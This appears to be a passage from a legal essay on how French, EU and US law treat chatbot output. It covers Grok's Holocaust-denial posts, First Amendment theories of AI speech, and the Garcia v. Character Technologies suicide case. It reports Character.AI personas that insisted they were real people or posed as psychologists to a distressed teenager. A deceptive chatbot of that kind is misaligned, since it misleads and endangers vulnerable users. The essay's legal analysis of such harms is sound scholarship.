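French prosecutors move more slowly and have to prove their case. In July 2025 the Paris prosecutor's office (2025) announced an inquiry into alleged manipulation of X's algorithm and fraudulent extraction of data. It later widened the inquiry after complaints about Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes from Grok. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, filed one of the complaints about Holocaust denial, which it describes in *Perquisition dans les locaux de X* (2026). Such associations can take a complaint to prosecutors when no individual could sue.

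On 3 February 2026 investigators searched X's French offices, and the Paris prosecutor's office (2026) summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, for voluntary interviews in April. Musk did not appear. On 6 May the case passed to investigating judges. Prosecutors asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, including X and xAI, under formal investigation. The suspected offences include contesting crimes against humanity, "facilitated" by Grok. The word implies that someone committed the offence through Grok, but prosecutors will still have to show who. Musk had called the original inquiry "politically motivated", according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

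A criminal case can hold the people in charge responsible, and a court must decide whether the particular words were illegal before it convicts anyone. This protects lawful expression better than an administrative block, although the threat of prosecution may make companies overcautious long before any verdict. Prosecution also doesn't help the people who saw the post in its first days.

#### Poland and the European Commission

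Grok had also called the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, "a fucking traitor". Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, warned that his country had the means to stop X from operating, but on 9 July 2025 he asked the European Commission to investigate under the Digital Services Act, as Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* reports.

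The Act largely avoids the problem of intent. Under Articles 34 and 35, very large platforms such as X must assess the systemic risks of their services, including the spread of illegal content, and take measures to reduce them. The Commission can therefore examine how X prepared for Grok without showing that anyone intended a particular post to appear. Other European and national laws still determine which content is illegal. People, including members of a targeted group, can complain to a national regulator about a breach, but a complaint is not a substitute for a claim for damages.

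Progress has been slow. IT-Online reports that the Commission called xAI to a technical meeting on 15 July 2025 and sent X questions on 19 September that covered the antisemitic posts. The Commission opened a formal investigation into Grok on 26 January 2026, after the scandal over sexualised images. Officials would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The investigation was still open in early December 2026, almost 17 months after Poland's letter.

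Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have included it either way. If the Commission agrees, it could find a breach without ruling on each post. She also doubts that the Act will do much about contested content if the Commission cannot enforce it against images of child abuse, which almost everyone agrees are illegal. Hate speech is harder because the line between a crime and an offensive opinion varies even within the European Union.

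An order to reduce risk could change Grok's design for all its European users, and perhaps for everyone if xAI prefers to run one version. It could also encourage the company to suppress lawful answers, because a regulator is more likely to notice a hateful post than Grok's refusal to answer a question about history.

The American government already objects to how the Commission enforces the Act against X. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, not over anything Grok had posted. X and Musk are challenging that decision in the EU's General Court, and in September 2026 the United States applied to intervene on their side (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). A Commission spokesman replied that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make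 laws protecting its citizens (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

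## Whether machine output is speech, and Jones's later answer

The European Commission can investigate Grok under the Digital Services Act without deciding whether the chatbot's posts are speech, but in an American court the same posts would raise a First Amendment question almost immediately. In *Constructing AI Speech* (Yale Law Journal Forum, April 2024), Kaminski and Jones argue that what looks like a crisis in one area of law can be routine in another. Their essay compares areas of law, whereas Jones's 2018 article compared countries.

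Kaminski and Jones argue that law and technology shape each other, in ways that reflect a society's priorities and who holds political power. They therefore reject the common question of whether AI "disrupts" the law, because it assumes that law can only react to inventions. Using a method they call "legal construction of technology", they take one area of law at a time and examine what it regulates, which values it serves and which institutions apply it. These features largely determine how lawyers in that area will make sense of a new machine.

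In *Search King v. Google* (2003), a web company sued Google, claiming it had deliberately lowered the company's PageRank, Google's score for ranking sites. The court held that the score was an opinion about a site's importance, which the First Amendment protects. Figueroa (2026), in *The Mutations of Machine Speech*, contrasts this with the 2014 *Google Spain* ruling, in which the European Union's Court of Justice treated a search engine's indexing as the processing of personal data, so people can ask Google to remove links about themselves. A federal trial court in Oklahoma decided *Search King*, not the US Supreme Court as Figueroa states, so other courts are free to disagree.

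### One wrong answer in four areas of law

Suppose a woman describes a wild mushroom to a chatbot, which tells her it is edible. She eats it and ends up in hospital.

If she sues, the company may raise the First Amendment. In Kaminski and Jones's account, the amendment governs "speech" and "speakers", serves several theories of why free speech matters and operates largely through the courts. It applies even to a private lawsuit because a court that imposes liability is part of the government, as the Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* explains. The judge would have to consider both coverage (whether the answer counts as speech at all) and protection (whether the law may penalise it anyway). In one precedent, *Winter*, the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher liable for a book that misidentified poisonous mushrooms as edible. The law professor Jane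 Bambauer, whose article Kaminski reviewed for the legal site Jotwell, would extend that result to a chatbot whose answer resembles a book, but thinks a developer might owe a higher duty if the answer resembles professional advice. An answer to one person about one mushroom seems closer to professional advice.

Content-moderation law regulates platforms and networks, and tries to balance harm against free speech and innovation. Companies make most individual decisions, while courts and regulators apply statutes such as Section 230 and the Digital Services Act. If the chatbot had replied inside a social network's foraging group, the questions would be who supplied the false identification and what the network did once other members reported it. This framework suits a private conversation less well, because nobody else sees the answer and it may have no other author.

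Risk regulation treats the chatbot as a complex system that might hurt people. It aims to reduce both physical harm and harm to dignity, usually through specialised regulators, who can start work before anyone falls ill. They would want to know how often the chatbot misidentifies fungi and whether the company should make it refuse to identify them. The woman's poisoning would be useful evidence, but a regulator's order would not normally compensate her.

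Consumer protection law governs dealings between businesses and consumers to keep markets fair and efficient. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general enforce much of it. They would examine how the company sold the chatbot. The company may have deceived her if its advertisements promised reliable identification of wild food, but the same wrong answer might break no consumer rule if the company made no such promise and gave a prominent warning.

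Kaminski and Jones see a machine's lack of human intent as a problem only under the First Amendment. Judges in First Amendment cases are used to human speakers who mean something, and intent often affects whether speech is protected as well as whether the amendment covers it at all. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for instance, the Supreme Court required proof of a speaker's state of mind before a state could punish a threat. A safety regulator counting poisonings needs no such proof, and an advertisement can mislead customers whatever its writer intended.

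This argument is persuasive as long as the missing intent is the chatbot's. But intent can still matter indirectly in content moderation, because a platform's duty to remove a hateful post may depend on a criminal offence that requires intent.

### Whose speech it would be

Few people in the First Amendment debate claim rights for today's chatbots themselves. The philosopher Étienne Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, separates the possible rights of the AI, its users and its developers, and doubts that a machine without interests has anything for a right to protect. Kaminski took a bolder position before she worked with Jones on *Constructing AI Speech*. In *SIRI-OUSLY 2.0*, Massaro, Norton and Kaminski argued that the First Amendment may protect speech by "strong" AI, meaning hypothetical machines that can think, to show how little existing doctrine depends on the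 speaker being human. In the Jotwell review, Kaminski also agreed with Bambauer that free speech protections would cover the output of AI programs. The method in *Constructing AI Speech* is therefore compatible with First Amendment coverage.

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson base protection for chatbot output on the rights of developers and users. Developers train a model to produce some kinds of content and avoid others, so its output partly reflects their choices. Users have an interest in hearing what it produces. Étienne Brown quotes their example of a law restricting AI output that criticises the government or discusses abortion or climate change. A theory that put such a law wholly outside the First Amendment would be hard to accept, even if no person wrote the censored sentences.

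Cass Sunstein supports the listeners' side of this argument with *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). The American government had refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, and the Supreme Court recognised that the refusal affected the First Amendment rights of Americans who wanted to hear him. But the Court upheld the refusal, so the government can still win a case that involves listeners' First Amendment rights.

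They also offer less protection for a harmful falsehood than for a political argument. The woman wanted to know whether the mushroom would poison her, so a wrong answer was useless to her. Étienne Brown discusses the philosopher Marciel's view that a right to information rests partly on citizens' interest in being well informed. That interest could justify leaving chatbots unregulated, but it could also justify rules against misinformation.

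Salib (2024) argues that AI outputs are not protected speech. When ChatGPT produces a text, no one is communicating through it, so it is neither the company's speech nor the user's. Salib worries that laws against dangers such as AI-assisted bioterrorism must limit what a model can output, and that full constitutional protection could defeat them. Salib would still apply the First Amendment, less strictly, when the government burdens people's speech by regulating the tools they use for it. This leaves some defence against a law banning AI from criticising the government, though a weaker one than Volokh and his co-authors want.

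A possible compromise would make protection depend on how much a human contributed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* gives a hypothetical in which someone tells an AI agent to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI" and leaves it to choose the targets, words, images and outlets. A state then bans autonomous electioneering. The person has an opinion but has composed none of the messages. Some copyright applicants have been in a similar position, asking for rights in pictures that a machine made. The approach makes sense for a swarm of political posts but is harder to apply to the mushroom answer, because the user contributed only a question and the developer only a general ability to answer.

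### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida faced the coverage question in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, its two founders and Google after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. He had spent months talking to the app's "Characters", chatbots that imitate fictional people, celebrities and others, and had become especially attached to one based on *Game of Thrones*. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the First Amendment barred every claim and that the app was not a product. At this stage the judge hears no evidence and takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, as the court explains in its *Order* (2025).

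Garcia's lawyers relied on the missing intent. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* reports that they cited *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), on the intent to convey a particular message, and an older case about a supposedly talking cat. The company replied that the cat case had nothing to do with listeners' rights. *Johnson* does not help Garcia much either. It concerned flag burning, and courts look for an intended message mainly to decide whether conduct is expressive, a test they don't usually need for words.

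Judge Anne Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", because the defendants had not adequately explained why words assembled by a language model are speech. She did not rule that chatbot output falls outside the First Amendment, and the company could have raised the point again once there was evidence.

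In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman says he thinks the judge was plainly wrong, because speech is stringing words together. He thinks she could sensibly have asked who the speaker was. He also notes that emphasising listeners let the defendants invoke the First Amendment without admitting that they published the chatbot's words, an admission that could hurt them in a defamation case. The tactic made their argument harder to follow and probably contributed to the judge's doubts.

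The judge allowed most of the case to continue, including claims for negligence and deceptive trade practices. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. On product liability, she treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included having no age checks and no way to report problems.

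In July 2025 she refused the defendants permission to appeal immediately, partly because the case would have gone forward even if they won the appeal, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025). On 7 January 2026 the parties told her that they had settled, and the court dismissed and closed the case before any appeal court had considered her remark about speech. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that they had 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case. In April the court gave them more time. In June the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2026) on a dispute over lawyers' fees still described the case as settled and closed.

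### Whether another area of law avoids the First Amendment

Garcia's lawyers had described the chatbot as a defective product and the company as a business that misled its customers. Neither description depends on the chatbot having intentions. But Lyons argues that these labels don't change the nature of a claim whose alleged harm comes entirely from what a chatbot said. Lyons compares the case to *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), in which the Supreme Court set aside damages for emotional distress against a church that had picketed a soldier's funeral. Lyons would apply strict scrutiny, which allows a restriction only if it serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it.

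Goldman makes a related objection to the judge's distinction between the app and the ideas in it, arguing that nobody can explain what is wrong with the app without discussing what it does. That is true of a claim that a chatbot should have answered a suicidal message differently, but a missing age check is easier to separate from the conversation. Goldman thought the First Amendment also ruled out compulsory age checks, but the Supreme Court weakened that argument in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites.

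Legislatures face the same difficulty when they write rules in advance. In *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that most current proposals are "content-based restrictions that trigger and fail strict scrutiny", and gives as examples bans on AI companions for minors and sweeping bans on expert advice from AI. The second example is more convincing. A law forbidding chatbots to discuss medicine singles out a subject, and it would block a correct warning about the mushroom as well as the false reassurance. A law on companions could instead regulate design features, such as simulated typing or constant prompts to return, although a company would probably call those expressive too.

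In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that platforms make expressive choices when they decide which posts to show and in what order. Étienne Brown observes that a developer's decision to stop its chatbot from saying certain things looks similar. But in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech and therefore denied it Section 230 protection.

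Consumer protection claims are easier to defend because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. A regulator could punish the company for falsely advertising its chatbot as a reliable guide to mushrooms without deciding whether the chatbot's answer is speech. The argument is harder to make when the chatbot itself makes the misleading claim. Garcia alleged that some Characters insisted they were real people and that others carried labels such as "Psychologist". Goldman considers these part of the game, not marketing, but a fourteen-year-old in distress may not have taken them that way.

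Risk regulation can also avoid part of the objection, because a duty to test a model and report its error rate does not restrict what the model may output. Fining the company for each false answer would restrict it and raise the constitutional question again.

Kaminski takes the objection seriously. In the Jotwell review, Kaminski doubted that product liability for defamation would survive the Supreme Court's insistence on intent in cases like *Counterman*, but saw some room for it. *From Gods to Google*, a 2025 article that Kaminski co-wrote, calls the First Amendment a "well-known barrier to sensible technology regulation" and traces the problem to cases about religious speakers, according to the Yale Law Journal's *Margot E. Kaminski*. When a claim depends on the words themselves, changing the area of law therefore usually postpones the constitutional question. But it can also change the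 answer, because a judge may review a rule about advertising or testing less strictly than a ban on a subject.

### Making bots identify themselves

California's SB 1001, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot online to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive that person about the content of the communication and thereby encourage a purchase or influence a vote. People who clearly disclose that the account is a bot are not liable. Because the law is worded to depend on the intent of the person using the bot, applying it doesn't require deciding what the bot meant.

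In *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo warned that even a disclosure rule can restrict speech. One concern is that bots can inform, entertain and criticise, and a general duty to label them would cover a satirical or artistic bot as well as one that manipulates voters. California's law reduces this problem by applying only to sales and votes, but that leaves out a great deal. A companion chatbot that claims to be human to keep a lonely teenager talking may fall outside the law unless someone can connect the deception to a purchase.

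Lamo and Calo also worried about enforcement. If the authorities suspect that an account is a bot, its owner may have to identify themselves to prove otherwise, losing the anonymity that the First Amendment often protects. This is a serious problem for a dissident with an anonymous account, but it hardly affects ChatGPT or Grok, whose operators are publicly known.

Their remaining objection is that labels make censorship easier. Once bots have to identify themselves, a platform or a foreign government can filter out everything that carries the label, regardless of content. A legislature could forbid its own agencies to use the labels this way, but it has little control over what other countries do.

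Disclosure would not have helped the woman with the mushroom either, because she knew she was talking to a chatbot and believed it anyway. She needed it to answer correctly or refuse to answer.

Jones took a similar approach to people's legal roles in *The Character of Consent* (2024), a history of web cookies and their consent pop-ups. She traces the pop-ups to three areas of law, each of which gives the consenting person a different role: the "data subject" of data protection law, the "user" of communications privacy law and the "privacy consumer" of consumer protection law. Jones attributes much of the trouble with digital consent to confusion about which role a person is consenting in, and to what.
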